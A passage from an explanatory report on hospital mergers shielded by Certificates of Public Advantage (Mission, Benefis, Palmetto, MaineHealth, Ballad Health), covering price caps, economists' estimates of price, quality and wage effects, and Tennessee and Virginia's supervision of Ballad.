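Mission's margin cap covered the whole system, including its doctors and its hospitals in other counties, but its cost cap covered only Mission Hospital in Asheville. The economist Cory Capps examined this mismatch in 2011 for Park Ridge Hospital, a nearby competitor, building on Vistnes's work for the state.

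Capps explained at the FTC workshop that Mission could raise prices in Asheville and stay within its limits on margin and costs by spending money outside Mission Hospital, for instance on buying doctors' practices. That spending lowered the system's margin but did not count toward the cost cap. Mission could do the same by shifting costs to other parts of the system in its accounts.

Mission could also raise prices without exceeding the margin cap by acquiring hospitals with lower margins than its own. Vistnes calculated that Mission Hospital's operating margin was about 5.1%, but the system's was 4.5% once he included the small hospitals it had acquired in McDowell and Mitchell counties. For a system with $1 billion in annual revenue, that difference of 0.6 percentage points would allow about $6 million a year in higher prices.

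By 2011 Mission had also agreed to manage a hospital in Transylvania County and was planning to add another in Macon County. It wanted to join Pardee Hospital in building an outpatient center on the Henderson County border and to move many patients there from Asheville, which Mission said would free space for more complex cases. Vistnes accepted that patients could benefit, but he pointed out that a price cap limited to Mission Hospital would not cover the new center. He also understood that the same people usually negotiated the contracts for Mission's hospitals at about the same time, which would make informal tying easier.

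None of this proves that Mission expanded to evade its caps. Vistnes gave no opinion on its motives, and he noted that a small rural hospital might benefit from a stronger owner. Capps had worked for a competitor, and he used no price data, so his review covered only what the rules allowed. But the two economists agreed on the main flaws, and Vistnes had reached that view while working for the state.

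The certificate stopped Mission from employing more than 20% of the primary care doctors in its two home counties. Vistnes suggested dropping this limit because he saw little evidence that Mission could use its doctors to shut out other hospitals. But Capps thought the lack of trouble might mean that the limit was working, and he proposed raising it to between 30% and 50%.

Capps also doubted that any set of rules would stay effective for the life of a certificate. Outpatient care brought in perhaps 20% to 30% of a typical hospital's revenue in the late 1990s and about half by 2019. Looser rules adapt to such changes better than detailed ones, but they are easier to evade from the start.

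McCarthy (2011) presented Mission's defense to state legislators in *The Mission Health System COPA*. McCarthy, who had designed Montana's revenue cap, said that Mission's prices were "well within the mainstream," that its costs were close to the median for comparable hospitals, and that it had met the margin cap every year. He also showed how quickly other systems were growing. For example, Carolinas HealthCare System, based in Charlotte, listed seven hospitals in western North Carolina and employed 1,712 doctors.

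Hospitals without a certificate were expanding too, which is a reasonable defense of Mission's expansion. The cost figures are also evidence that Mission Hospital itself was not wasting money. The price figures are less persuasive because McCarthy's chart averaged payments from all payers. Government programs accounted for most of Mission's business, so the average could have hidden high commercial prices. Meeting the margin cap does not answer the criticism either, because Vistnes and Capps had argued that Mission could raise prices without exceeding the cap.

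Mission's chief executive, Ron Paulus, asked for fewer restrictions at the same hearing. Mountain Xpress' *Fair care?* quotes him as saying that Mission "must have the freedom to serve our region." The North Carolina General Assembly's *Modify COPA Agreement/Mission Health* (2011), a senate bill, would instead have required officials to adopt Vistnes's recommendations with some changes. An accounting firm hired by the state then reviewed Mission's compliance from 2007 to 2011, and Mission presented the results as a success, according to the Hendersonville Lightning's *Mission says report confirms efficient health care delivery*. The legislative committee recommended no changes to the certificate, Mountain Xpress reported.

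### Ballad Health's price rules

Tennessee wrote its rules for Ballad Health after these weaknesses were known, and it regulates prices directly. The rules are in the Terms of Certification (TOC), which set out Ballad's obligations and how the state checks them. Addendum 1 to the Tennessee Department of Health's *Fifth Amended and Restated TOC Governing the COPA* (2026) governs the prices in every insurer contract that Ballad has signed, renegotiated or repriced since the merger. Ballad's chief financial officer must certify compliance each year.

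Addendum 1 also covers list prices, which hospitals keep in a file called a chargemaster. Few patients pay these prices, but some insurers have agreed to pay a percentage of them. Ballad may change them as it likes, subject to a yearly review by the COPA Monitor, the person appointed to audit its compliance. The Monitor compares the total increase since the merger with a cumulative inflation adjustment, and any excess triggers a remedy.

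Because the comparison is cumulative, Ballad can save unused increases for later. Suppose the adjustment grows by 3% a year and Ballad raises its list prices by 2% a year for six years. In the seventh year it could raise them by about 9% and still pass the test. This gives Ballad some flexibility, but it also means the test would not prevent a sudden increase.

Other rules limit how Ballad can use its market power in negotiations with insurers:

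- It must negotiate in good faith with every insurer and may not unreasonably refuse to deal with new or small ones.
- It may not demand to be an insurer's only hospital system, or require an insurer to avoid other providers in the area.
- It may not insist on clauses that stop insurers from steering patients toward cheaper or better providers.
- It may not own or run a health plan.

If the merged hospital and an insurer can't agree, they must try mediation. The state can then require final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits one proposal and the arbitrator chooses between them. The loser pays the winner's costs. This discourages extreme demands, since an arbitrator is likely to reject them. It also gives the insurer back some of the leverage it lost when the merger removed the other hospital system.

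The ban on anti-steering clauses helps only where patients have another provider. They may have one for scans or outpatient surgery, but Ballad runs the only hospitals in much of the region. Tennessee also limits the share of doctors in many specialties that Ballad may employ in its two main counties, which makes it harder for Ballad to expand in the way that worried Mission's critics. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Well Does State Supervision of Hospital Mergers Work* (2019), the price caps are meant to stay in force even if the state ends the certificate or repeals the COPA law.

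The Monitor, Joseph Landsman, found in the Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate Of Public Advantage Monitor Annual Report* (2026) that Ballad complied with the pricing rules in the fiscal year ending June 2025. He wrote that he had worked with Ballad case by case as it renegotiated insurer contracts and had noted no violations. The cumulative increase in list prices was below the inflation adjustment, but he gives neither figure in his discussion. Ballad's internal auditors found that a few hospital units had not always given departing patients the required list of competing providers, and later confirmed that the units had corrected this.

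FTC staff had worried that insurers would not dare to report violations. Landsman's involvement in the contracts partly answers that concern, because he did not have to wait for a complaint. His finding is good evidence that Ballad followed its price rules.

### Compliance and competitive prices

The Monitor's price check is much weaker evidence about whether the merger raised prices, because it compares Ballad's prices with a formula. To measure the merger's effect, he would have to compare them with what two competing systems would have charged, which nobody can observe directly.

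The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a state allows prices to grow by 3% a year, and a merged hospital raises its prices by 2.8% a year while similar hospitals that still face competition raise theirs by 2%. After seven years, the merged hospital has complied with the limit every year, but its prices have risen about 6% relative to theirs. Its compliance record would be the same if the competing hospitals had also raised prices by 2.8% a year.

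Tying the cap to prices at other hospitals helps only if those hospitals face competition. Lien Tran, an economist at the FTC, told the agency's workshop that Mission's official comparison group could include hospitals that had merged. If mergers had raised prices at those hospitals too, Mission could match their prices and still charge more than a competitive hospital would.

Callister thought Great Falls might have ended up with one hospital even without the merger, because the city's population had not grown in about 50 years and government programs covered roughly three-quarters of Benefis's business. If so, the alternative to the merger would have been an unregulated monopoly, and a price cap could have kept prices lower than they would otherwise have been.

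## What studies found about prices, quality and wages

Economists estimate a merger's effect on a hospital's prices by comparing the hospital with similar ones that did not merge. Their studies suggest that a well-designed limit can hold a merged hospital's prices near those of its peers for years, and that prices jump when the limit ends. Newer work suggests that the lower prices may come with worse care.

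### How economists estimate a price effect

Studies usually estimate a merger's effect on prices with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the percentage change at peer hospitals from the change at the merged hospital over the same years. Palmetto Health in South Carolina raised its prices by about 45% in the first five years of its COPA, while two hospitals of similar size raised theirs by an average of 58%. Measured against those two, the merger's effect was minus 13 percentage points, even though Palmetto had become much more expensive.

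Researchers who study COPAs estimate their effects separately for the years when the certificate was in force and the years afterwards. If a price limit works, the merged hospital's prices should stay close to those of its peers until the limit ends, then rise above them.

Most of these studies use the cost reports that hospitals file with Medicare, because the public data do not include actual contract prices. Leemore Dafny, a Harvard economist, developed the standard formula in 2009:

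price = (inpatient charges × (1 − discounts / total charges) − Medicare payments) / (non-Medicare discharges × case-mix index)

Suppose a hospital bills $200 million for inpatient care at list prices and gives discounts averaging 60%, so it collects $80 million. If Medicare pays $35 million of this, the other $45 million is payment for 4,000 other patients, or $11,250 each. Dividing that by the case-mix index, which measures how complex a hospital's cases are, gives the adjusted price. If the index is 1.25, the adjusted price is $9,000.

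The formula removes Medicare patients but not Medicaid patients, whose rates the state sets. Suppose commercial insurers pay $12,000 per patient, Medicaid pays $6,000, and each covers half of the remaining patients. The measured price is $9,000. If Medicaid's share rises to 60%, the measured price falls to $8,400, although no insurer is paying less. The method is therefore reliable only if the Medicaid share stays fairly steady or the researcher adjusts for changes.

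The choice of peer hospitals can also bias the comparison. It will understate the harm if the peers have merged too, or if they include local rivals that raise their prices when the merged hospital does.

### Mission Health

Lien Tran and Rena Schwarz, economists at the FTC, compared Mission Health's prices in 1996–1998 with those in 1999–2008. They stopped at 2008 because the recession might have distorted later figures. They concluded that Mission had raised its inpatient prices by at least 20% more than comparable hospitals did, despite the caps on its margins and costs.

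Their preliminary results, in workshop slides published by the FTC (2019), varied with the comparison group:

- Against 18 hospitals with at least 200 beds, the excess was 22%, which was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.
- Against 11 hospitals with at least 300 beds, it was 19% to 21% and not significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.
- Against seven hospitals with at least 400 beds, it was 27% to 30% and significant at the usual 5% level.

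Comparing Mission with North Carolina's official benchmark group produced an estimate of similar size, but it was not statistically significant. The group included government-owned hospitals and hospitals that had merged locally. A regulator relying on this comparison could not have shown with confidence that Mission was overcharging, which may help explain why the state kept finding Mission in compliance.

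Dafny pointed out that Mission's two hospitals had been collaborating under a COPA since December 1995, so the study's baseline years, 1996–1998, may not show how they behaved as independent competitors. If they had already begun to raise prices together, the study would understate the total effect.

For the second estimate, Garmon and Bhatt studied the four mergers of competing hospitals that states had shielded with COPAs before 2015, in *Certificates of Public Advantage and Hospital Mergers* (2022). They compared each one with a "synthetic control," a weighted mix of other hospital systems in the same state. By their estimate, Mission's prices averaged 25% higher than expected through 2015. Most of this came from large increases several years into the certificate, which is consistent with the worry that Mission had learned to work around its caps.

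After the legislature repealed the COPA law in 2015, Mission's prices rose by another 38%, according to FTC staff. This increase came before the for-profit company HCA bought Mission in February 2019, so the change of owner does not explain it. The increase suggests that the caps, though weak, had held prices down somewhat.

### Benefis Health

Great Falls, Montana, is the clearest success for price regulation. Christopher Garmon compared Benefis Health, the city's regulated monopoly, with hospitals in Billings and Missoula, two Montana cities that each still had two hospitals. This was a demanding comparison because those hospitals faced competition. Benefis's inpatient prices followed theirs closely while its revenue cap lasted.

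Montana's legislature ended the certificate in 2007. Benefis's prices then rose 20.3% relative to those of the four hospitals in Billings and Missoula. Garmon repeated the comparison with two other groups to check that the result did not depend on those four hospitals. Benefis's prices rose 21.2% relative to nine large Montana hospitals and 32.7% relative to hospitals in ten two-hospital cities elsewhere in the region. Garmon estimated the probability of getting each result by chance at 2% or 3%.

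The cost reports available to Garmon in 2019 began in 1997, a year after the merger. Garmon filled the gap with state compliance reports, which showed that Benefis's prices fell at first but by 2005 were about 50% above their 1995 level. A later version of the research covered 1992 to 2013 and reached the same conclusion. The chief executive of Benefis said he had not seen the increases the study found.

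### Palmetto Health

Palmetto's prices rose by nearly 80% in its first decade under a COPA, but prices at comparable South Carolina hospitals rose about as much. Kishan Bhatt, then a graduate fellow at the FTC, compared Palmetto with six groups of hospitals. For the original COPA period, his estimates of Palmetto's prices ranged from 13% below those of its peers to 15% above. Only the lowest estimate was statistically significant, and it was based on two hospitals.

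These estimates are too imprecise to show that the merger had no effect. The highest, 14.8%, has a standard error of 12.1 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9% to 39%. Bhatt also had to exclude data after 2008 because the share of patients recorded as being on Medicaid fell sharply after that year, even though the share of South Carolinians on Medicaid did not.

Unlike Mission and Benefis, Palmetto also faced competition. It treated about 60% of hospital inpatients in Columbia, and Providence Health and Lexington Medical Center treated the rest. FTC staff acknowledge that either the COPA or these rivals could have held Palmetto's prices down. Competition is a somewhat better explanation, because Palmetto's prices did not rise faster than its peers' after South Carolina dropped the explicit price conditions in 2003.

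### MaineHealth

Maine regulated only the hospital that MaineHealth acquired. Prices there rose 8% to 13% more than at peer hospitals while the certificate was in force, but this increase was not statistically significant. Prices at MaineHealth's unregulated flagship in Portland rose 38%.

After the certificate expired in 2015, prices at the acquired hospital increased by almost 50%, and its quality fell on most measures. FTC staff report that prices at the flagship increased by 62% after expiry and by an average of 50% over the whole period since the merger. The 62% appears to be measured from before the merger, because 50% is halfway between 62% and the 38% increase while the certificate was in force. If so, prices at the flagship rose only about 17% further after the certificate ended.

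The researchers thought MaineHealth had used its new market power at its flagship, the hospital the state did not supervise. But they noted that MaineHealth's other acquisitions might have contributed, so this one may not account for all of the 38% increase.

### What the four cases add up to

The table gives the main price estimates, each relative to peer hospitals.

| Hospital | Years studied | Under the COPA | After it ended |
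|---|---|---|---|
| Mission, first study | 1996–2008 | At least 20% higher; significant against most groups | Not studied |
| Mission, second study | Up to the 2019 sale | 25% higher on average | Another 38% |
| Benefis | 1992–2013 | In line with peers | At least 20% higher; significant |
| Palmetto | 1992–2008 | No clear excess | COPA still in force |
| MaineHealth, acquired hospital | 2003–2018 | 8–13% higher; not significant | Almost 50% higher |
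| MaineHealth, flagship | 2003–2018 | 38% higher | 62% higher |

Garmon and Bhatt concluded that COPA regulation, "if properly designed, can effectively constrain prices" even without competition. They found that two of the four COPAs were so poorly designed that the hospitals evaded the regulation. All but one of the four expired or ended after lobbying by the hospitals, and large price increases followed.

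The price increases after repeal are evidence that regulation had been working, since removing an ineffective limit would not have changed prices. This matters as much as the increases themselves, which opponents of COPAs tend to stress. But the merger is permanent, so a limit that works for ten years only partly protects patients.

The evidence for successful regulation is also thinner than "two of the four" suggests. Palmetto still had rivals, so Benefis is the only case where a state clearly kept prices competitive across a whole merged system after its last local rival had gone. Maine did something similar at one hospital, but prices rose at another. Dafny told the FTC workshop that the experience of one COPA is a poor guide to others.

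### Ordinary mergers as a yardstick

Most hospital mergers raise prices by much less than the worst COPA mergers did. *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, 2023) used insurance claims to study 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016. Prices at the merging hospitals rose by about 5% on average relative to other hospitals, and by more when the merging hospitals were close substitutes for patients. The paper also reviews other studies, which found average increases between 2.6% and 9%, depending on which mergers they covered and how they measured prices.

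These averages are a low benchmark for COPAs because they include many mergers that did little to reduce competition. Mergers in markets that already had few hospitals are a fairer comparison. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Hospital Consolidation Matters* (2024) quotes the economist Martin Gaynor as saying that price increases of 20% or 30% are common after such mergers and some reach 65%.

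By that standard, Mission's 25% price increase looks like the result of an unregulated merger. Benefis's record looks better. A merger that left the city with one hospital might have been expected to raise prices by 20% or more, and prices rose by about that much after the cap ended.

Brand and colleagues also found that price effects take four or five years to appear in full, probably because hospitals renegotiate their insurer contracts at different times. A study that covers only the first few years after a merger may therefore miss part of the increase.

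### Why a price limit can lower quality

A hospital can gain from better care by charging more for it or by attracting patients from competitors. A price limit largely prevents it from charging more, and a merger with its main competitor leaves few patients to attract. A price-regulated monopoly may therefore have less reason to invest in quality than either a price-regulated hospital with competitors or an unregulated monopoly.

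*Hospital Mergers and Antitrust Immunity* (Garmon and Kmitch, 2017) tested this prediction in Albany, Georgia, where Phoebe Putney bought Palmyra in December 2011. Phoebe had no COPA, but a local hospital authority could regulate its prices, and it completed the purchase before the Supreme Court denied it antitrust immunity.

In 2012 the combined inpatient price at Phoebe and Palmyra was 43% higher than at a synthetic control built from other Georgia hospitals. It then moved back toward the control. The spike most likely occurred because Palmyra's patients came under Phoebe's more expensive contracts. In 2011 Phoebe's average price was over $11,000, compared with $6,700 at Palmyra, so insurers could pay far more for the same patients even if Phoebe raised none of its own rates.

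Quality at Phoebe fell on many measures relative to other Georgia hospitals owned by local authorities. Patient satisfaction dropped by five points there but rose at the other hospitals. Laura Kmitch told the FTC workshop that death rates for heart attack, stroke and pneumonia patients also worsened relative to the comparison group, though the change for heart failure was not significant. The decline was sharpest around the time of the merger, so some of it may have come from the disruption of combining two hospitals rather than from weaker competition.

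The price results are hard to attribute to regulation because the FTC was still fighting the merger in court, which gave Phoebe a separate reason to keep prices down.

### COPA mergers against unregulated ones

A newer study asks whether it is better for a state to regulate a merger than to let it go ahead without conditions. Chun, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust*, used hospital data from 1996 to 2022 to compare three groups:

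- 39 hospitals in seven mergers that had COPAs or similar immunity
- 166 hospitals in 44 mergers without such conditions, in states that had a COPA law at some other time
- 266 hospitals that belonged to a system throughout and did not merge

The seven mergers in the first group include Phoebe Putney, as well as Ballad and the recent mergers in West Virginia and Texas, which the older studies could not cover. Mission and Benefis are missing because they merged too early for the data.

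The researchers used hospitals that had not merged, or not yet, to model how prices and other outcomes normally changed. They then predicted what each merged hospital's results would have been without its merger, and subtracted the prediction from the actual result. Each estimate used up to six years of data from before the merger and four years from after it.

COPA mergers usually reduce competition more than other mergers, so the researchers gave more weight to the unregulated mergers that most resembled COPA mergers. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each hospital's percentage market share and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. After weighting, both groups of merged hospitals averaged a little over 3,000.

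The table below shows the main results, averaged over the four years after a merger. The first two columns compare merged hospitals with what the researchers predicted would have happened without a merger.

| Outcome | COPA mergers | Unregulated mergers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient price | −7.3% | +6.0% | −13.3 points |
| Deaths within 30 days | +0.8 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points (not significant) |
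| Heart attack deaths | +0.6 points | −0.2 points (not significant) | +0.9 points |
| Heart failure deaths | +1.0 point | +0.3 points | +0.7 points |
| Pneumonia deaths | +0.6 points | +0.9 points | −0.3 points (not significant) |

The price result strongly supports regulation, because COPA hospitals charged less than they would have without merging, while similar unregulated mergers raised prices. The death rates cover Medicare patients treated for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. About 13.8% of these patients at COPA hospitals died within 30 days, so an increase of 0.8 percentage points is large.

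The researchers repeated the analysis for the mergers that reduced competition most. Among these, the price gap between COPA and unregulated mergers was 11.1 points, and the gap in death rates was 0.5 points and statistically significant.

Chun and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a hospital that maximizes profit under a price cap. The hospital's best choice of quality is:

quality = (e / (1 + e)) × (price cap − basic cost) / cost of each unit of quality

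Here *e* measures how strongly patients respond to quality when they choose a hospital. Suppose the cap is $10,000, the basic cost of treating a patient is $8,000 and each unit of quality costs $100. If *e* is 1, the hospital provides 10 units of quality. If a merger leaves patients with fewer alternatives and *e* falls to 0.5, the hospital provides about 6.7 units. If the state then lowers the cap to $9,500, the hospital provides 5. Most of the COPA hospitals were nonprofits, which may care about quality for its own sake, so the model probably exaggerates the effect for some of them.

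The model predicts that death rates should rise most where prices fall most. The researchers found this pattern among COPA hospitals but not among unregulated mergers. They estimate that each percentage point of lower price growth was associated with a 0.83-point increase in mortality. The direction of this relationship is more credible than its size, because at that rate their average price reduction of 7.3% would imply about 6 more deaths per 100 patients, not the 0.8 they found on average.

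### How far to trust the mortality result

The mortality finding is less secure than the price finding because it depends on how the researchers define a hospital's market. With a radius of 25 miles, death rates at COPA hospitals rose by 0.3 points more than those at unregulated mergers. The gap was 0.1 points with a radius of 15 miles and 0.6 with 30 miles, and only the 30-mile gap was statistically significant. Deaths from heart attack and heart failure were higher at every distance.

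Another concern is that much of the evidence dates from the pandemic, because Ballad and the West Virginia system merged in 2018 and the two Texas systems in 2020. The COPA hospitals were in counties averaging about 94,000 people, compared with 1.1 million for the hospitals that had not merged. If the pandemic affected small communities differently, some of that difference could appear in the estimates as an effect of the merger.

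Ballad may also account for a large part of the result. It began with about 19 hospitals, and the researchers weighted all 39 COPA hospitals equally. They intended to study only years when COPA rules were in force, but Tennessee suspended several of Ballad's conditions in March 2020 and did not restore them all until 2022.

The researchers estimated that lower prices saved $551 million a year, while about 230 extra deaths a year, valued at $2.5 million each, cost $575 million. They concluded that COPAs are poor substitutes for antitrust enforcement.

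However, the two figures use different baselines. The saving compares COPA mergers with unregulated mergers, while the cost of deaths compares them with no merger. If both are measured against no merger, the saving shrinks to roughly $300 million, and COPAs look considerably worse. If both are measured against unregulated mergers, the cost of the extra deaths shrinks to perhaps $200 million, which is less than the saving. The study therefore supports blocking these mergers over regulating them, but it does not show that a state should leave a merger unregulated if it will happen anyway.

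### Mergers under consent decrees

A state can also impose conditions through a consent decree, a settlement between its attorney general and the merging hospitals after an antitrust challenge. Chun and colleagues found five mergers under such decrees, involving 19 hospitals. Only the Massachusetts decree capped price growth. The other four mainly required the hospitals to negotiate with insurers in good faith, backed by measures such as outside review or binding arbitration.

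Prices at these hospitals were 2.5% lower than predicted without a merger, but the difference was not significant. Costs per patient fell by 11.3%, and death rates fell by 0.4 points. These results look better than those for COPAs, but the researchers put little weight on them because the group was small and the decrees varied widely. The hospitals were also in much less concentrated markets, where a merged hospital would have had less market power.

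### Wages and jobs

A hospital merger can also reduce competition for workers. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt found in 2021 that wages grew more slowly after mergers that greatly increased concentration among hospital employers. Four years after such a merger, wages were 6.8% lower for nurses and pharmacy workers than they would have been without it, and 4.0% lower for skilled non-medical workers. The study did not focus on COPA mergers, but FTC staff knew of no COPA that had tried to address the effect on wages.

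Chun and colleagues found that average hourly wages rose by 8.1% after COPA mergers, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.7% after unregulated ones. But employment in the job categories they studied fell by 26%, compared with 10% after unregulated mergers. The cuts affected administrative staff and support workers such as cleaners and kitchen staff.

The researchers think the cuts may explain the higher average wage. Suppose a hospital employs 100 people at $20 an hour and 100 at $40, for an average of $30. If it dismisses 30 of the lower-paid workers, the average rises to about $31.76, although nobody has received a raise. The researchers also suggest that losing cleaners, kitchen staff and administrators could have contributed to the higher death rates, but they did not test this directly.

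Pay for nursing and pharmacy staff fell by 2.3% after COPA mergers, a change that was not statistically significant. It rose by 3.9% after unregulated mergers, and the difference was significant. The nursing figures come from the "nursing administration" line of hospital cost reports, so they may be a poor measure of bedside nurses' pay.

### The FTC's unfinished study

Nearly all the price evidence on COPAs covers inpatient care only, because researchers can't estimate outpatient prices well from the public cost reports. The evidence therefore omits about half of a typical hospital's revenue. It also omits total spending, which can rise even at constant prices if a hospital moves patients to more expensive sites or provides more services. The detailed case studies all cover certificates that states issued between 1995 and 2009, under rules quite different from Ballad's.

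In October 2019 the FTC began a study that could fill many of these gaps. According to the American Hospital Association (2019), the agency ordered Ballad Health and Cabell Huntington Hospital to provide billing, discharge and wage data. It also ordered five insurers, including BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee, to provide claims for individual patients. Claims record what insurers paid, so the FTC would not have to infer prices from hospital accounts.

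The FTC told a Tennessee legislator on April 1, 2026, that the study and its findings were not yet complete. The legislature was then considering a bill to let Ballad's certificate expire in 2028.

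## How Tennessee and Virginia supervise Ballad Health

Until the FTC finishes its study, most of the public evidence about Ballad comes from Tennessee and Virginia, which supervise it. Each state decides every year whether the merger still benefits the public, and both have found that it does in every decision they have released. Ballad pays for Tennessee's supervision and supplies most of the data both states use.

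### Tennessee's supervisors

The Tennessee Department of Health's *Fifth Amended and Restated Terms of Certification* (2025) divide the work as follows.

| Supervisor | Main task | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Health department | Decides each year whether the benefits continue; imposes penalties | Ballad's reports, the Monitor's findings, public complaints |
| Attorney general | Advises on penalties; approves changes to the terms | Ballad's documents and staff, on request |
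| COPA Monitor | Audits Ballad's compliance | Ballad's records, insurer contracts and internal audits |
| Ballad's COPA Compliance Office | Investigates complaints | Complaints from employees, insurers and the public |
| Local Advisory Council | Recommends how to spend penalty money | Has no monitoring role |

The health commissioner, the attorney general and the Monitor can inspect any document that is not legally privileged and interview Ballad's directors and employees. They can also call a special meeting of Ballad's board with 30 days' notice. If too few directors attend, Ballad has violated its terms.

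The Monitor does most of the detailed checking. Larry Fitzgerald, a former University of Virginia Health System executive, held the job until he retired in 2024, and Joseph Landsman holds it now.

Ballad employs the compliance officer but needs the commissioner's written approval to dismiss them. The officer reports to a committee of Ballad's board and sends the Monitor a log of complaints at least twice a year. According to the Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage Department Annual Report* (2026), the department generally forwards the complaints it receives to the officer and the Monitor, who considers whether they need a formal investigation. Ballad therefore often gets a chance to resolve a complaint about itself before the state investigates. The department does not publish a summary of the complaints because state law exempts them from disclosure.

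The Local Advisory Council has eight to ten community leaders from the region. They have no formal role in judging whether the merger benefits residents.

Ballad pays the costs of all these supervisors, including the health department and the attorney general, so Tennessee's supervision is partly protected from budget cuts like West Virginia's.

Tennessee's dependence on Ballad for data is a bigger weakness. In the current Index, 15 of the 17 measures of access to care use Ballad's own records, self-assessments or analysis. Landsman's checks on spending start from work by Ballad's internal auditors, although he and his Virginia counterpart review the auditors' papers and trace the amounts to other reports.

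### Virginia's supervisors

Virginia's health commissioner makes the state's annual decision on the Ballad Health cooperative agreement. Two full-time employees, a monitor and an analyst, work only on cooperative agreements, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Virginia State Health Commissioner's Annual Decision Regarding the Ballad Health Cooperative Agreement* (2026).

A technical advisory panel advises the commissioner on how Ballad reports its quality. The panel consists of outside hospital and insurance executives, quality experts, a consumer and employer representative, and Ballad's own medical and finance chiefs. It met three times in fiscal year 2025. Virginia also has a council of officials from several state agencies. The council stopped meeting during the pandemic and did not resume until December 2024.

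Virginia's staff review Ballad against 49 conditions, most of which come from 41 commitments the hospitals made in their application. If Ballad complies with the conditions, the commissioner may find that the benefits still outweigh the harm. The review therefore mainly checks whether Ballad has kept its promises, not whether patients are worse off without competition. For example, Condition 12 requires Ballad to run a quality program and report its results. In fiscal year 2025, 7 of Ballad's 17 quality metrics were worse than before the merger, but Virginia still found in Ballad's favor.

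Some conditions no longer apply, including the promise to keep every Virginia hospital open as a health care institution, which expired in 2023. Virginia adopted Tennessee's pricing rules, and the two states' monitors check compliance together.

Virginia has also fallen behind at times. In 2024, its most recent decision covered fiscal year 2020. It has since caught up, issuing its decision on fiscal year 2025 in May 2026. Such delays create legal as well as practical risks, because Ballad's immunity depends on active supervision.

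### One yearly cycle

Ballad's fiscal year 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025. The review took almost another year:

1. **October and November 2025:** Ballad filed its report, then amended it. Ballad Health's *FY25 Ballad Amended Annual Report* runs to 121 pages. Tennessee requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each report.
2. **February 2026:** Landsman delivered his audit to Tennessee.
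3. **April 2026:** Tennessee's health department accepted his findings and decided that the merger still benefited the public.
4. **May 2026:** Virginia reached the same conclusion.

Landsman scheduled three listening sessions for randomly selected patients in November 2025, but nobody came. He then surveyed about 300 patients and 75 physicians. His audit for the Tennessee Department of Health records about 40 replies from patients and 8 from physicians. Of the 41 patients who gave an overall rating, 35 rated Ballad good or very good, as did all 8 physicians. With so few replies, the survey is poor evidence about patients or physicians in general.

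Ballad must give some departing patients a list of competing providers. The answers about this list were less favorable, with 14 of the 33 patients who responded saying they did not recall receiving it. Some may have forgotten, but the result is a reason to check further.

Landsman sometimes treated a lack of complaints as evidence of compliance. For example, he concluded that Ballad was following the rules on dealing with suppliers because no supplier had complained. This is weak evidence, since a supplier may have no other large hospital system in the region to sell to.

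If the department finds a violation, Ballad normally has 60 days to correct it or show substantial progress. After that, the department can take away executives' bonuses, order a payment, or change the terms if Ballad agrees. The department can end the certificate if the merger no longer benefits the public.

The listed payments are small for a company of Ballad's size. Ballad can owe $10,000 to $100,000 for each day a report is late, and up to $1 million for failures such as missing a spending commitment. The maximum for most pricing violations is $250,000, though an overcharge can also require a separate payment of up to $500,000 and refunds to insurers. In fiscal year 2025, Ballad's revenue and gains exceeded its expenses and losses by $224 million, so a $1 million payment would have been less than 0.5% of that surplus. The executives who make the decisions might care more about losing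 bonuses.

For fiscal year 2025, Landsman recommended no penalty. He called Ballad's accumulated shortfall in behavioral health spending the "major area of non-compliance," but noted that Ballad had reduced it two years in a row.

### The $308 million in spending promises

Ballad must spend $308 million over the ten fiscal years from 2019 to 2028. The hospitals had proposed roughly $450 million in their application, including about $150 million for a shared records system. The required total is lower because it includes only $8 million for exchanging patient records instead. Ballad did install a shared system in 2020, but its cost is not part of the $308 million.

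Only spending above a yearly baseline counts toward the $308 million. The states set the baseline for each category at the two old systems' average yearly spending in the years before the merger, and the baselines add up to about $101 million. Ballad therefore cannot cut an old clinic, open a new one and claim credit for the new one.

Tennessee's terms give an example for behavioral health, which covers mental health and addiction treatment. The baseline is $6,890,510, and the commitment for the year is $12 million. If Ballad spends $6 million on existing services and $13 million on new ones, it must first use $890,510 of the new money to fill the gap in the baseline. The remaining $12,109,490 still meets the commitment, and Ballad can carry the extra $109,490 into the next year.

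The baselines do not rise with inflation. The 2025 requirement was the same dollar amount as at the start, although wages and supplies cost much more by then. Ballad can therefore meet it while providing somewhat less of the original services.

Both states must also approve Ballad's three-year spending plans. Ballad may exceed its yearly budget for an initiative by up to $250,000 or 20%, whichever is greater, and still count the extra spending. Anything above that needs the Monitor's approval.

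This rule led Tennessee to disallow almost $1 million of Ballad's spending for 2025:

| Category | Ballad reported | Tennessee disallowed | Tennessee allowed | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral health | $14,089,522 | $917,720 | $13,171,802 | $12,000,000 |
| Research and medical training | $13,800,838 | $71,298 | $13,729,540 | $12,000,000 |

Ballad had asked in September 2025, more than two months after the fiscal year ended, to add overhead costs to the behavioral health plan and employee pay to the research and training plan. Landsman found that the requests exceeded the limit. In January 2026 the interim health commissioner, John Dunn, refused to count the excess.

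The refusal shows that Tennessee checks Ballad's claims, but it had limited consequences. Ballad still met the year's requirement in every category. Tennessee had objected mainly because Ballad made its request late. Ballad asked in time for similar costs for the following year, and Dunn approved them in the same letter as the refusal, raising the allowed overhead for one behavioral health initiative from $470,000 to $2,165,000.

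By June 2025, after seven years, Ballad had spent about $257 million, or 83% of the total it committed to spend over ten years. About $32 million of that exceeded the full commitments for rural and children's services, and Ballad cannot use extra spending in one category to cover a shortage in another. Without the excess, it had met 73% of the ten-year total.

| Category | Spent by June 2025 | Ten-year commitment |
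|---|---|---|
| Behavioral health | $44.7 million | $85 million |
| Research and medical training | $57.2 million | $85 million |
| Population health | $61.4 million | $75 million |
| Rural health | $52.5 million | $28 million |
| Children's services | $34.9 million | $27 million |
| Exchange of patient records | $6.3 million | $8 million |

These are Virginia's figures, which differ slightly from Tennessee's. Ballad still has to spend about $40 million on behavioral health in three years, and at its 2025 spending rate it would fall just short.

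### How Ballad earned an A

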